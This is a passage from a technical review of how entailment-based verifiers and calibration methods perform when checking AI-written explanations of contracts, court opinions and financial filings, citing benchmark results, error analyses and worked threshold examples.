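Language models found entailment much more often than the annotators did. Wang and colleagues gave five models the annotators' guidelines, and the models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 68%. For all five, the most common error was labeling a neutral example as entailed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this on 20.3% of all examples and made the reverse error on only 2.5%. If 48% of the examples were neutral, Claude labeled about 42% of the neutral ones as entailed. By the same calculation, the lowest rate among the five models was 25%.

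A more formal method helped only one of five models. Wang and colleagues had each model translate the text into logical formulas, then used the program Z3 to test whether the hypothesis followed. With Claude's translations, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 74.5%, and neutral examples wrongly labelled as entailed fell to 3.9% of the data. The other four models lost accuracy because their translations often contained errors or left out facts that the proof needed.

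There is a good case for the lawyer's reading, because people who write contracts rely on law and ordinary usage and don't state everything. If a contract requires an employee to follow all instructions, a lawyer will take it to exclude instructions to commit a crime. Strict logic can also produce results that few clients would accept. One agreement covered all information disclosed, regardless of the way or form of disclosure. Wang and colleagues held that this did not entail that confidential information may include spoken information, because treating speech as a form of disclosure requires a further assumption. A metric that marks such statements as unsupported will penalise explanations that are correct and useful.

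The case for strict logic is that parties often end up fighting over unstated assumptions. Suppose a contract's only wording on termination is "the agreement may be terminated with 30 days' notice". An explanation that reads "you may terminate with 30 days' notice" assumes that either party can terminate. That may well be right, but a client about to terminate would want to know that it isn't written in the contract. If the verifier makes the same assumption without flagging it, the explanation passes and no lawyer considers the question.

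Even the strict standard requires some interpretation, because logic alone cannot determine which meaning the writer of an ambiguous hypothesis intended. Under the guidelines in *Know Your Limits*, permission to disclose information to affiliates does not entail permission to disclose it. That is correct if the hypothesis means permission to disclose it to anyone at all, but the entailment holds if it means permission to disclose it to at least one person or entity.

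The choice of standard greatly affects a score. In the 400 relabelled examples, 72 hypotheses lost the entailment label and 15 gained it, a net loss of 57. If all 400 hypotheses were claims in an explanation tool's output, its faithfulness score would fall by 14 percentage points with no change in the text. Researchers who publish a score should therefore state which standard the labels and the verifier's instructions follow. As a compromise for individual claims, Wang and colleagues suggest finding the smallest set of assumptions that would turn a neutral label into entailment and asking a lawyer whether to accept them.

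Strict logic can also be too lenient. Brackin studied privacy policies that promise "we do not sell your personal information" but elsewhere describe giving customers' details to advertising partners. The two statements do not logically contradict each other, because giving is not necessarily selling. Yet in a 2022 settlement with the retailer Sephora, California's attorney general treated sharing data with advertising partners as a sale. An explanation that repeats the promise would mislead the customer but still get a near-perfect entailment score when checked against the sentence that contains it.

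### Claims about court opinions

Lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in parentheses saying what the case decided. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) uses this format for PARCEL, a benchmark of 3,396 claims about decisions of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. A language model first wrote 849 supported claims about 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025, using real notes from lawyers' briefs as models of style. It then used these claims to write about 1,700 that the decisions contradict and about 850 that they do not support. Seven language models then received one claim at a time, along with the full decision.

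| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims accepted as supported | Claims with missing support accepted as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

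The seven models wrongly scored 15.4% of the claims with missing support as entailed, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted claims. Llama accounts for much of the gap, but without it the figures are still 9.9% and 4.3%. Two-thirds of PARCEL's unsupported claims are contradictions, so the combined false entailment rates are lower than they would be on text where unsupported additions are more common. For example, GLM-4.7's combined rate is 4.0%, but a lawyer using it to check a tool that mostly invents details should expect something closer to 9.6%, its rate on claims with missing support.

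The hardest type was invented citations, where the claim is that the decision discussed a relevant earlier case it never mentions. The models labelled 72% of these claims correctly on average, with Llama at 24% and the others between 73% and 95%. Among the contradicted claims, the hardest were those that attributed the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge or the reverse, at 86% correct. The easiest were those that changed a condition, such as turning "admissible if" into "admissible regardless of", at 97%. Identifying who is speaking requires following the structure of the whole opinion, while a changed condition usually conflicts with a single sentence.

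Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong. One claim described an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision says only that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which is the same offence, so PARCEL labels the claim "not found". According to Demir and Canbaz, the models answered wrongly because legal knowledge from their training overrode the text.

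A verifier should not use outside knowledge when the task is to check the text alone, because it would then accept a claim that states the general law correctly but misreports what this court decided. But the claim about the accident is true, and a New York lawyer would accept it at once. The disagreement about standards also appears in a benchmark's labels. An evaluator can avoid this disagreement by adding the statute to the premise, which then supports the claim without outside knowledge.

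The models' high scores on PARCEL probably overstate how well they would check real explanations. The claims are synthetic and labelled according to the instructions used to generate them, so a claim meant to be false could be labelled false even if it came out true. Demir and Canbaz used Gemini 3 Flash to collect the examples from briefs, and apparently to write the claims too, which may have helped it rank first. They suggest combining several models to catch more errors, but four or more of the seven models were wrong on 158 claims, so a majority vote could have failed on up to 4.7% of the benchmark, compared with about 3% for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

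Small NLI classifiers have had less testing on court opinions. In *HalluGraph*, Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with one such classifier, BART trained on MNLI. They generated 550 questions and answers about 25 commercial leases and another 550 about 25 appeal court opinions, then made a false version of each correct answer. The classifier's AUC was 0.92 on the leases and 0.69 on the opinions.

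*TRUE* measures ranking with AUC, short for "area under the curve". On the scale used here, guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Given one correct and one false answer about the opinions, the classifier would therefore score the false one higher about 31% of the time. AUC measures only the ranking, so if every correct answer scored 0.99 and every false one 0.95, the AUC would be a perfect 1, even though a cut-off of 0.5 would pass every false answer.

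The result for the leases is encouraging for a classifier that needs so little compute, but the errors were artificial and some were easy to detect. Noël and colleagues often swapped a name for one that appeared nowhere in the document, such as "Parkview Realty Inc." for "Westfield Properties LLC". A real explanation is more likely to confuse the landlord with the tenant, both of which appear throughout a lease. Noël and colleagues also had a stake in the comparison, because they were testing the classifier against their own method, which matches names and relationships between the answer and the source. Their method scored 0.94 on the leases and 0.84 on the opinions. The gap on the leases is small for a test based on 25 documents, but the gap on the opinions is large enough to suggest a real weakness in the classifier.

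PARCEL corrupts claims in seven ways, but none of them states a rule correctly and drops its exception, and *HalluGraph* does not describe such errors either. For contracts, this may be the most serious gap. An evaluator can test for this error by asking a lawyer to choose 50 clauses with exceptions and write two statements about each, one complete and one without the exception. The lawyer should word the incomplete statements as firm rules, such as "the recipient may never keep copies", so that they are wrong under either standard of entailment. The share of incomplete statements that the verifier accepts is its false entailment rate for this error.

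## How entailment scores behave on financial text

Numbers cause much of the difficulty in financial text. An explanation of a company's results often contains a calculated figure that does not appear in the source. A figure that does appear there may come from the wrong year or the wrong line of a table. Training data drawn from photo captions and news summaries gives a verifier few examples of either problem.

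### Where the errors come from

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), a study of how to check financial figures, reproduces Apple's income statement for the 2025 financial year. The first five rows of this table use that statement, and the last three are invented.

| Source of error | Source text | Claim | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived figure | Revenue 416,161; gross profit 195,201 | Gross margin was 46.9% | Entailment, but only after a division |
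| Unit | Revenue 416,161, in a table headed "USD millions" | Revenue was $416,161 | Contradiction |
| Period | Gross profit and revenue for 2024 and 2025 | Gross margin was 46.2% in 2025 | Contradiction; 46.2% is the 2024 figure |
| Percentages | The same figures | Gross margin rose by 0.7% | Contradiction; it rose by 0.7 percentage points, or 1.5% |
| Sign | Operating income 133,050; income before taxes 132,729 | Other items added $321 million to income | Contradiction; they reduced it |
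| Hedged wording | Costs could rise next year. | Costs will rise next year. | Neutral |
| Restated figure | The 2024 report gives 2024 revenue as $5.0 billion. The 2025 report restates it as $4.8 billion. | Revenue in 2024 was $5.0 billion. | Depends on which report is the premise |
| Accounting knowledge | The company wrote down its goodwill by $2 billion. | The write-down used no cash. | Entailment for an accountant, neutral under strict logic |

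Tables add to the problem because the meaning of a cell depends on its row, its column and often a heading several lines above. If a program extracts the cells as plain text, it can drop the heading that gives the unit or the brackets that mark a loss.

AI systems make such mistakes in practice. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 190 wrong answers that AI agents gave to questions about company finances. One agent, asked to judge how significant a segment of Caterpillar's business was, divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. It should have divided by the revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. Another compared Walmart's figure for 2025 with Tesla's for 2024. A third correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6, then reported an increase of $6 million.

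### FinNLI and the case for domain shift

The main test of NLI on financial sentences is *FinNLI*, by Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025). It has 21,304 premise-hypothesis pairs, with 16,200 for training, 1,800 for development and 3,304 for testing. The premises are real sentences from annual reports, SEC filings and earnings calls. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the hypotheses, with instructions to produce one for each label. A filter then removed pairs whose wording gave away the label.

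Three annotators with a background in finance labelled every test pair, and the majority decided the final label. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, but accepted only 53.6% of the statements that GPT-4 had written as entailments, compared with 75.5% of Llama's. Many of the GPT-4 statements they rejected contained an extra detail that the premise did not support, which is the same fault a verifier has to catch in an explanation.

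The table shows how the main models scored on the test set, using macro-F1.

| Model | Trained on FinNLI? | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 78.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | No | 74.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 74.6 |
| BART-large-MNLI | Yes | 74.2 |
| BART-large-MNLI | No | 72.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | No | 69.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 34.9 |
| FinMA 30B, tuned on financial tasks | No | 29.5 |
| FinMA 7B, tuned on financial tasks | No | 23.2 |

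BART's accuracy fell from 89.9% on MNLI to 70.9% on FinNLI, and DeBERTa's fell from 91.1% to 68.3%. Magomere and colleagues attribute these drops to domain shift. Premise length is not the cause, since FinNLI's premises average 23 words, about the same as MNLI's.

The choice of test pairs probably explains a large part of the drop. Magomere and colleagues ran a general NLI classifier on the candidate pairs, then deliberately chose some where its label matched the intended one and some where it did not. Annotators later changed the intended label in 14% of the matching pairs and 47% of the others, so the classifier had labelled 86% of the matching pairs correctly and at most 47% of the others. If each group made up half of the test set, it could score no more than about 66%. Even if three-quarters of the pairs were matching ones, it could score no more than 76%. BART and DeBERTa were trained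 on similar data and probably share many of the classifier's errors. They would probably have lost fewer points on a random sample of financial sentences.

BART's scores also depended heavily on how the hypotheses were worded. BART scored 80.4 on hypotheses written by Llama and 65.2 on those written by GPT-4, although both models worked from the same kinds of documents. It scored 78.3 on hypotheses written like a finance textbook and 60.7 on those written like social media posts. This suggests that financial language was not the main obstacle, since the textbook style should then have been harder.

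Some evidence suggests a real domain effect. BART scored 76.0 on earnings calls and about 70 on annual reports and filings. This fits its training on MNLI, which includes telephone conversations. DeBERTa showed the same pattern, but its gap was only two or three points.

Training on FinNLI raised BART's score by only two points, which also suggests that unfamiliar language is not the main problem. This evidence is not conclusive, because nobody had checked the training labels. In the last round of annotation, the experts changed 23% of the labels that Llama had produced with the same prompt as the training labels.

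Magomere and colleagues read 60 of Llama 3.1 70B's 683 errors. In 26% of them, the model had assumed something that the premise did not state. Another 16% involved financial knowledge and 6% involved arithmetic, together less than a quarter of the sample. Tricky wording caused 8%. The other 44% were ambiguous, often because a sentence from an earnings call referred to something said earlier. As with contracts, the model most often erred by labelling neutral pairs as entailed.

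All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current verifiers. The FinMA results are still a useful warning, because FinMA 7B, a version of Llama 2 7B with extra training on financial tasks, did worse than Llama 2 itself. Magomere and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the model less able to handle a task it had not seen before.

### Reasons for credit decisions

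In *Natural Language Inference as a Judge*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested NLI on explanations written by models, whereas FinNLI tests single sentences. They gave three small language models the records of 100 applicants from a public German credit dataset. The models classified each applicant and listed 1,872 reasons in total. Two of the researchers labelled every reason and found factual errors in 72 (3.9%).

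For the factual check, the premise was the applicant's record and the hypothesis was one reason. A DeBERTa classifier with no extra training found the errors with an F1 of 0.28. That beats flagging every reason, which would score about 0.07, but it is too low to be useful. GPT-4o scored 0.32 when asked a simple yes-or-no question. After training on labelled reasons from the same study, DeBERTa reached 0.82.

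The low starting score may come partly from the method, since Wu and colleagues dropped the neutral probability, and dropping it can let invented details pass. The score after training is probably higher than it would be in other uses, because the test and training reasons came from the same three models and the same 100 applicants.

Wu and colleagues found a more common problem in 329 of the reasons (17.6%), which counted against the decision they were meant to support. For example, a model might give a weakness in an application as a reason to approve it. A check against the record would miss this because the weakness may be real. The statement about it then follows from the record and gets a high entailment score, even though a weakness is no reason to approve an application.

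### Why a verifier has to redo the arithmetic

Suppose an explanation states that Apple's gross margin in 2025 was 49.6%. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. The income statement gives both amounts, in millions of dollars, but not the ratio:

gross margin = gross profit ÷ revenue = 195,201 ÷ 416,161 = 46.9%

The explanation has swapped two digits, so the false statement differs from the true one only in its figure, and neither 46.9 nor 49.6 appears in the table. A verifier that does not do the division has no basis for scoring the statements differently. It will reject both if it treats a missing figure as unsupported, or accept both if it relies on the matching words. Changing the cut-off cannot separate them, because their scores would be almost the same.

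*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that recomputes such figures. The system splits an answer into claims and sorts them into six types, one of which is calculated figures. For each calculated figure, it picks the formula from a library of 47, takes the inputs from the table cells, does the calculation and compares the result with the figure in the answer.

The comparison needs a tolerance because companies and explanations round their figures. *FinGround* allows a difference of 0.5%. If that means 0.5% of the figure, any margin from 46.7% to 47.1% would pass. A difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to about $830 million on Apple's revenue. *VeriFin* allows only half a unit in the last digit, so it would accept 46.9% and reject 46.8%. *FinVerBench* (2026) points out that rounded statements leave some cases undecidable, so no tolerance is right for every claim.

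On *FinGround*'s main test, the system had an F1 of 91.4 at detecting false claims, compared with 76.3 for HHEM, a general fact-checking model. On calculated figures alone, *FinGround* scored 90.2, compared with 71.3 for SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether a model gives consistent answers. Guo and colleagues built both the system and the test set, and they used the first version of HHEM with its default cut-off, so the gap is weak evidence of how *FinGround* would compare with a current verifier. A separate check is somewhat reassuring. Three finance specialists labelled 200 answers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the system scored 90.8.

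Small errors were harder to catch. *FinGround* caught 71.4% of errors in which the false figure was within 5% of the true one. This test had only 50 claims, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 59% and 84%. A looser rule for flagging figures caught 89% of these small errors but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

Hedged language, such as "approximately" and the "may" and "could" of risk disclosures, caused 52% of the false alarms. Restated figures caused another 31%, because the evidence contained both the old value and the new one. An evaluator can avoid some of these by recording which filing the explanation should describe and giving the verifier only that filing.

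### Finding the right inputs

Recomputing a figure helps only if the inputs and the formula are right. Guan and colleagues sorted the agents' 190 wrong answers by the earliest mistake in each. In 145 (76.3%), the agent had missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. Another 32 (16.8%) used the wrong definition, method or interpretation, eight compared things that were not comparable, and three used the wrong period. Only two (1.1%) began with an arithmetic or sign error, so rerunning the calculations would have caught very few of the mistakes. A language model assigned these categories in one pass and nobody checked them, but even a fairly high error rate would not change that conclusion.

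*VeriFin* therefore chooses the inputs and the formula without relying on the answer under test. It uses XBRL, a format in which US companies tag each reported figure with its accounting concept, period and unit. The formula comes from the question, the company's filing or a list of standard definitions. Z3, the logic program that Wang and colleagues used on contracts, then tests whether the inputs, the formula and the answer are consistent. If the system cannot establish an input or a formula, it gives no verdict.

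Hall and colleagues tested *VeriFin* on answers from six language models to three sets of questions. It accepted none of the answers they had labelled as wrong, while a language model acting as judge accepted many. When GPT-5.5 answered 67 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the judge accepted nine of its ten wrong answers, as calculated from the published accuracy and precision. On another 403 questions, the judge accepted 31 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers and rejected two at most. These models are current or nearly current, so using a strong language model does not remove the need to recompute.

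*VeriFin*'s record of no false acceptances needs some qualification. On FinanceBench, it accepted only ten answers from each of two of the weaker models, and ten correct answers out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%. The largest set, XBRLFiling, is close to an ideal case for the method because Hall and colleagues built its 600 questions from the same relationships between reported figures that *VeriFin* uses to check answers.

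The drawback was lower coverage. On the 403 questions, *VeriFin* rejected 28 of GPT-5.5's correct answers and gave no verdict on 80. Some false rejections happened because *VeriFin* selected the wrong inputs, as when it checked a correct figure for 2025 against figures for 2026. An analyst would have to review those cases by hand, which may be acceptable for a valuation, but a faithfulness score that left them out would cover only the claims that are easiest to check.

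*FinVerify*, which Guan and colleagues built partly on the same approach, had mixed results on longer answers. It accepted 21 of the 190 wrong answers, while a language model judge accepted 120. But it also rejected 65 of the 167 right answers, while the judge rejected 12. *FinVerify* had an advantage in this comparison because it had tables from the filings that the judge did not.

A judge can also be far too strict. On XBRLFiling, the judge in the study by Guan and colleagues rejected 247 correct answers, about half of the total. The researchers had removed the subtotals from the evidence, so the judge had to add up the components itself. An evaluator who prompts a language model to check financial figures therefore can't assume whether it will tend to accept wrong figures or reject correct ones.

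### What training on financial text adds

Tuning a verifier on financial examples generally improves its score, but the gain may not come from catching more errors. In *FinGround*'s tests, 500 financial examples raised HHEM's F1 from 76.3 to 81.7, and 1,000 raised SelfCheckGPT's from 72.8 to 79.4. HHEM's gain came entirely from a better cut-off, with no retraining.

In *FISCAL*, Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on 14,304 examples about financial figures. They took real passages from FinanceBench and used language models to edit them, for example by changing a value, moving a figure to another year or deleting the evidence. The table compares the results on their own test set and on FinDVer, a separate set of claims about financial documents. The false entailment rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

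| Verifier | Test set | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | False entailment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | FISCAL | 71.7% | 58.2% | 14.8% |
| MiniCheck with financial training | FISCAL | 86.7% | 85.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | FISCAL | 89.5% | 98.5% | 19.5% |
| MiniCheck | FinDVer | 69.2% | 45.6% | 7.2% |
| MiniCheck with financial training | FinDVer | 75.6% | 58.4% | 7.2% |

On FinDVer, all of the improvement came from accepting more supported claims. This matters because a verifier that rejects half of all correct statements is of little use. But the trained verifier accepted the same share of unsupported claims as before, so a company would not catch more errors by choosing it. On the FISCAL test set, GPT-4o had both the highest accuracy and the highest false entailment rate of the three verifiers.

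Training on other financial tasks may not help. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could find errors in financial documents, and found that training on financial question answering, summarisation or classification did not make them better at it. Errors in financial reasoning were the hardest to find, because finding them required multi-step calculations and knowledge of financial rules.

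Financial training can even reduce the reliability of a model that writes explanations. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) had three versions of a Mistral model summarise financial texts. The original version invented an amount of money in 5.4% of its summaries. After training on financial writing, it did so in 82.5%, often inserting the same memorised figures into summaries of unrelated companies. Adding financial questions and arithmetic exercises to the training raised the rate to 90.8%. These models wrote text rather than checking it, so the result does not apply directly to verifiers, but it does mean that fluent financial language may be a reason to check an explanation more closely.

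### Which errors get through

As with court opinions, a verifier's overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of errors in the test. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen and colleagues measured this with questions from PHANTOM, the benchmark of SEC filings. They had a language model write nine types of false answer to each of 454 questions and used a second pass to confirm that the answers were false. They then prompted a language model to detect the false answers.

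| Type of false answer | Share missed |
|---|---|
| In the style of PHANTOM's own false answers | 46.8% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| Instruction drift | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 23.6% |
| Wrong entity | 17.6% |
| Wrong time | 11.1% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong or invented regulation | 5.3% |

A developer who tests a verifier only by changing figures in correct explanations could therefore greatly overestimate its value.

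For most types, the detector was more likely to miss an answer that differed a lot from the correct one. Chen and colleagues measured the difference in words, so replacing 46.9% with 12% counts as a small difference. This result seems to conflict with *FinGround*'s trouble with near misses, but the two are compatible if a single wrong figure is easy to catch when the right one appears in the source, and harder when it is close to the right one or checking it requires a calculation.

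Length and copying both help distinguish PHANTOM's original false answers from its faithful ones. The false answers are about twice as long and copy less from the filing. In a typical faithful answer, 55% of the three-word sequences also appear in the source, compared with 34% in a typical false one. The gap was much smaller in the answers that Chen and colleagues generated, which averaged 32% for faithful answers and 27% for false ones. A verifier that rewards copying would therefore look better on PHANTOM's original answers than on these newer ones.

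Chen and colleagues then rewrote the detector's prompt, and its accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.6%. They describe the new prompt as an instruction to judge each answer against the question, the source and the correct answer. Someone checking a new explanation of a filing has no correct answer, so the 95.6% is not an estimate of how well the detector would work in practice.

The test set is also unsuitable for measuring accuracy. It has 4,085 usable answers, all of them attempts to write something false, and 3,654 succeeded. The second pass judged the other 431 to be faithful, and they are the only faithful answers in the test. A detector that labeled every answer false would score 89.4%, above the original detector's 80.2%. A fairer test would withhold the correct answer and include many more faithful answers, of about the same length as the false ones.

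## Setting thresholds and calibrating the scores

An entailment score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the source supports the claim only if the verifier is calibrated, so that the source supports about 90 of every 100 claims with that score. Training does not ensure this, because a network that already labels nearly all its training pairs correctly can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the confidence of large networks had risen well above their accuracy for this reason. Calibration also depends on the mix of labels. SNLI has roughly equal numbers of each label, but the source may support nine-tenths of the claims in a set of explanations.

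### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram compares a verifier's scores with how often the claims are supported. The evaluator takes claims that qualified people have labelled, groups them by score and plots one point per group, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of supported claims on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated verifier lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that group are too high.

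Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share supported − average score|

Suppose a verifier scores 200 claims, which fall into three groups.

| Average score | Claims | Supported | Share supported | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
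|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.125, so the scores are off by 12.5 percentage points on average. The mean score is 0.675, but the source supports only 118 of the 200 claims, or 59%. An evaluator who reported the mean score as "faithfulness" would overstate the share of supported claims by 8.5 points.

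Published ECE figures often measure calibration for the top-scoring label rather than for entailment specifically. Guo and colleagues, for example, compare the probability of the top-scoring label with how often that label was right. A confident and correct "neutral" then counts in the verifier's favour, although it is little evidence that an entailment score of 0.9 is trustworthy.

A low ECE does not make a verifier useful. If 59% of 200 claims were good, a verifier that gave every claim a score of 0.59 would have an ECE of zero but could not tell a good claim from a bad one. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of six ways to detect unsupported text, the best-calibrated method came fourth at ranking examples, and the method that ranked them best had an ECE of 0.390. The NLI method had an ECE of 0.368 and gave 74% of examples a score between 0.9 and 1, whatever the correct label.

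Scores can also be calibrated on average but wrong for the claims that matter. Suppose the 100 claims scoring 0.95 consist of 50 close paraphrases, all correct, and 50 statements about clauses with exceptions, of which 30 are correct. Lowering the score to 0.80 would match the accuracy of the whole group, but it would be too low for the paraphrases and much too high for the statements about exceptions. A separate diagram for each type of claim would show this, but each would need its own labelled examples. Even the 60 claims in the middle group are too few to show that their gap isn't due to chance.

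### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p(entailment) = e^(z(entailment)/T) ÷ [e^(z(entailment)/T) + e^(z(neutral)/T) + e^(z(contradiction)/T)]

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With logits of 3, 1 and −1, the entailment score is 0.867 at T = 1 and 0.665 at T = 2. Some services return only probabilities, not logits, but temperature can still be applied. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the same scores.

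To fit T, a program tries different values on labelled claims and keeps the one with the lowest average loss, the same measure that training uses. If the verifier in the example has only two labels, supported and unsupported, the average loss is 0.643 at T = 1, 0.561 at T = 2 and 0.591 at T = 4, with the minimum almost exactly at 2. At T = 2, the three scores become 0.81, 0.55 and 0.25, and the ECE falls from 0.125 to about 0.03. This ECE is slightly too low because it comes from the claims used for fitting, so an evaluator should measure it again on fresh claims.

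Temperature scaling never changes which label has the highest probability. If a verifier wrongly gives "The recipient may keep nothing" the logits 3, 1 and −1, entailment remains the most probable label at every temperature. In the two-label example, the same 160 claims score above 0.5 before and after scaling. The source does not support 50 of them, so the false entailment rate at that cut-off stays at 61% (50 of 82). Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that always leaves the top label unchanged. Because the top label stays the same, scaling cannot improve accuracy, though users often count it as an advantage that accuracy cannot fall.

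With three labels, a claim can fail a fixed cut-off even when entailment is the most probable label. For example, at a temperature of T = 5, the logits 3, 1 and −1 give an entailment score of 0.47, which is below a cut-off of 0.5.

Calibrating on a small sample can make the scores worse. If the verifier happens to label every claim in the sample correctly, the loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, which pushes every score towards 0 or 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above, so that scaling can't make the verifier more confident than it was.

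### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A temperature can only stretch or shrink scores around the point where the labels are equally likely. With two labels it can never bring a score of 0.60 down to 0.50, which is what the middle group needs. Platt scaling adds a second number, which shifts all the scores up or down:

p(supported) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(az + b))

Here z is the logit for "supported" minus the logit for "unsupported". Setting a to 0.54 and b to −0.21 turns the three scores into 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, which match the outcomes. The shift b can also change verdicts, since original scores between 0.5 and about 0.6 now fall below 0.5.

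Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one, and it fits a step function. If the source supports 60% of the claims scoring 0.7 but only 50% of an equal number scoring 0.8, the method merges the two groups and gives both 0.55. Isotonic regression can correct distortions that Platt scaling cannot, but it can also fit noise in the sample. Merging also creates ties, so the evaluator can no longer rank some claims against each other.

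Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared them on eight classification problems and found that isotonic regression did worse when labelled examples were scarce. According to *Probability calibration*, in scikit-learn's user guide, isotonic regression should do at least as well when there are more than about 1,000 examples. Even that may not always be enough. Guo and colleagues had 2,259 labelled examples for a program that sorted news articles into 20 categories, and isotonic regression cut its ECE from 8.0% to 5.5%, while temperature scaling cut it to 4.1%.

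There is no agreed minimum number of labelled claims for Platt or temperature scaling. Platt scaling fits two parameters and temperature scaling fits one, so a few hundred claims is a reasonable start, provided that several dozen are unsupported. If 10% of claims are unsupported, 300 labelled claims contain only about 30 of them. None of the claims should come from the verifier's training data, because its scores there are unusually good and would make the correction too weak.

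### Choosing a cut-off from the costs

A false pass is an unsupported claim that the verifier accepts, and a false alarm is a supported claim that it flags. If p is the calibrated probability of support, accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false pass. Flagging it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a false alarm. Accepting is cheaper when p is above this cut-off:

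cut-off = cost of a false pass ÷ (cost of a false pass + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a law firm checks machine-written explanations of contracts. A false alarm wastes ten minutes of a lawyer's time, or $50. An error that reaches the client costs the firm $450 more, on average, than one a lawyer catches first. The firm minimizes its expected cost by sending an explanation to a lawyer when the probability that it is faithful is below 450 ÷ 500, or 0.9. A cut-off of 0.5 would be right only if the two mistakes cost the same.

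The table shows three policies applied to the 200 claims, using the verifier's original scores. The last column repeats the calculation for an internal memo, where a false pass costs only $150 and the formula gives a cut-off of 0.75.

| Policy | False passes | False alarms | Cost, client advice | Cost, internal memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept scores above 0.5 | 50 | 8 | $22,900 | $7,900 |
| Accept scores above 0.9 | 20 | 38 | $10,900 | $4,900 |
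| Flag everything | 0 | 118 | $5,900 | $5,900 |

For client advice, the firm would do best to have a lawyer read every claim. Applying the formula to calibrated scores gives the same answer, because the highest group's true support rate is 0.80, below the cut-off of 0.9. But an evaluator who applied 0.9 to the original scores would accept all 100 claims in that group and lose $5,000 compared with flagging everything. For the memo, the verifier saves $1,000.

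The firm could also have chosen the cheapest policy from the table without calibrating the scores. For a single decision with fixed costs, trying each cut-off on labelled claims is enough. Calibrated scores are more useful when costs differ from claim to claim, for example when an error about a liability cap would cost far more than one about the notice address.

Lawyers may find it hard to put a price on a false pass, but they can instead limit the false entailment rate. Conformal calibration sets a cut-off to meet that limit, using only claims labelled as unsupported. With 599 of these claims and a limit of 5%, the evaluator takes the 30th-highest entailment score, because 5% of 599 plus one, or 600, is 30. Every claim that scores no higher is flagged. On average, no more than 5% of new unsupported claims will then pass, if they come from the same source as the labelled ones. *The Semantic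 Illusion* (2025) set cut-offs this way with about 600 known hallucinations for each dataset. If one claim in ten is unsupported, finding 600 means labelling about 6,000 claims. The method does not limit false alarms, and with a weak verifier the cut-off may flag most of the supported claims.

### Why a cut-off may not transfer

Many tools accept claims that score above 0.5 because 0.5 is the middle of the scale. In *HalluScan*, three-quarters of scores are above 0.9. With scores like these, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 changes few verdicts, and the useful cut-offs may lie between 0.95 and 1. HHEM's gain on *FinGround*'s financial claims came entirely from a better cut-off.

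A cut-off tuned on news summaries could reject good explanations of contracts and accept bad ones. Correct explanations may score lower because they combine a clause with a definition, while incorrect ones may score higher because they reuse the clause's wording. There is no general rule for converting a news cut-off into one for contracts. Mishra and colleagues set a new cut-off on labelled examples when they moved a model from multiple-choice questions to yes-or-no checks of summaries, and anyone moving a verifier to contracts should do the same.

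The meaning of a score also depends on how common unsupported claims are. In the example, 68% of the supported claims (80 of 118) and 24% of the unsupported ones (20 of 82) scored about 0.95. If those rates stay the same and the source supports 90% of all claims, a claim that scores 0.95 has a 96% chance of being supported. If the source supports only 30% of claims, that chance falls to 54%.

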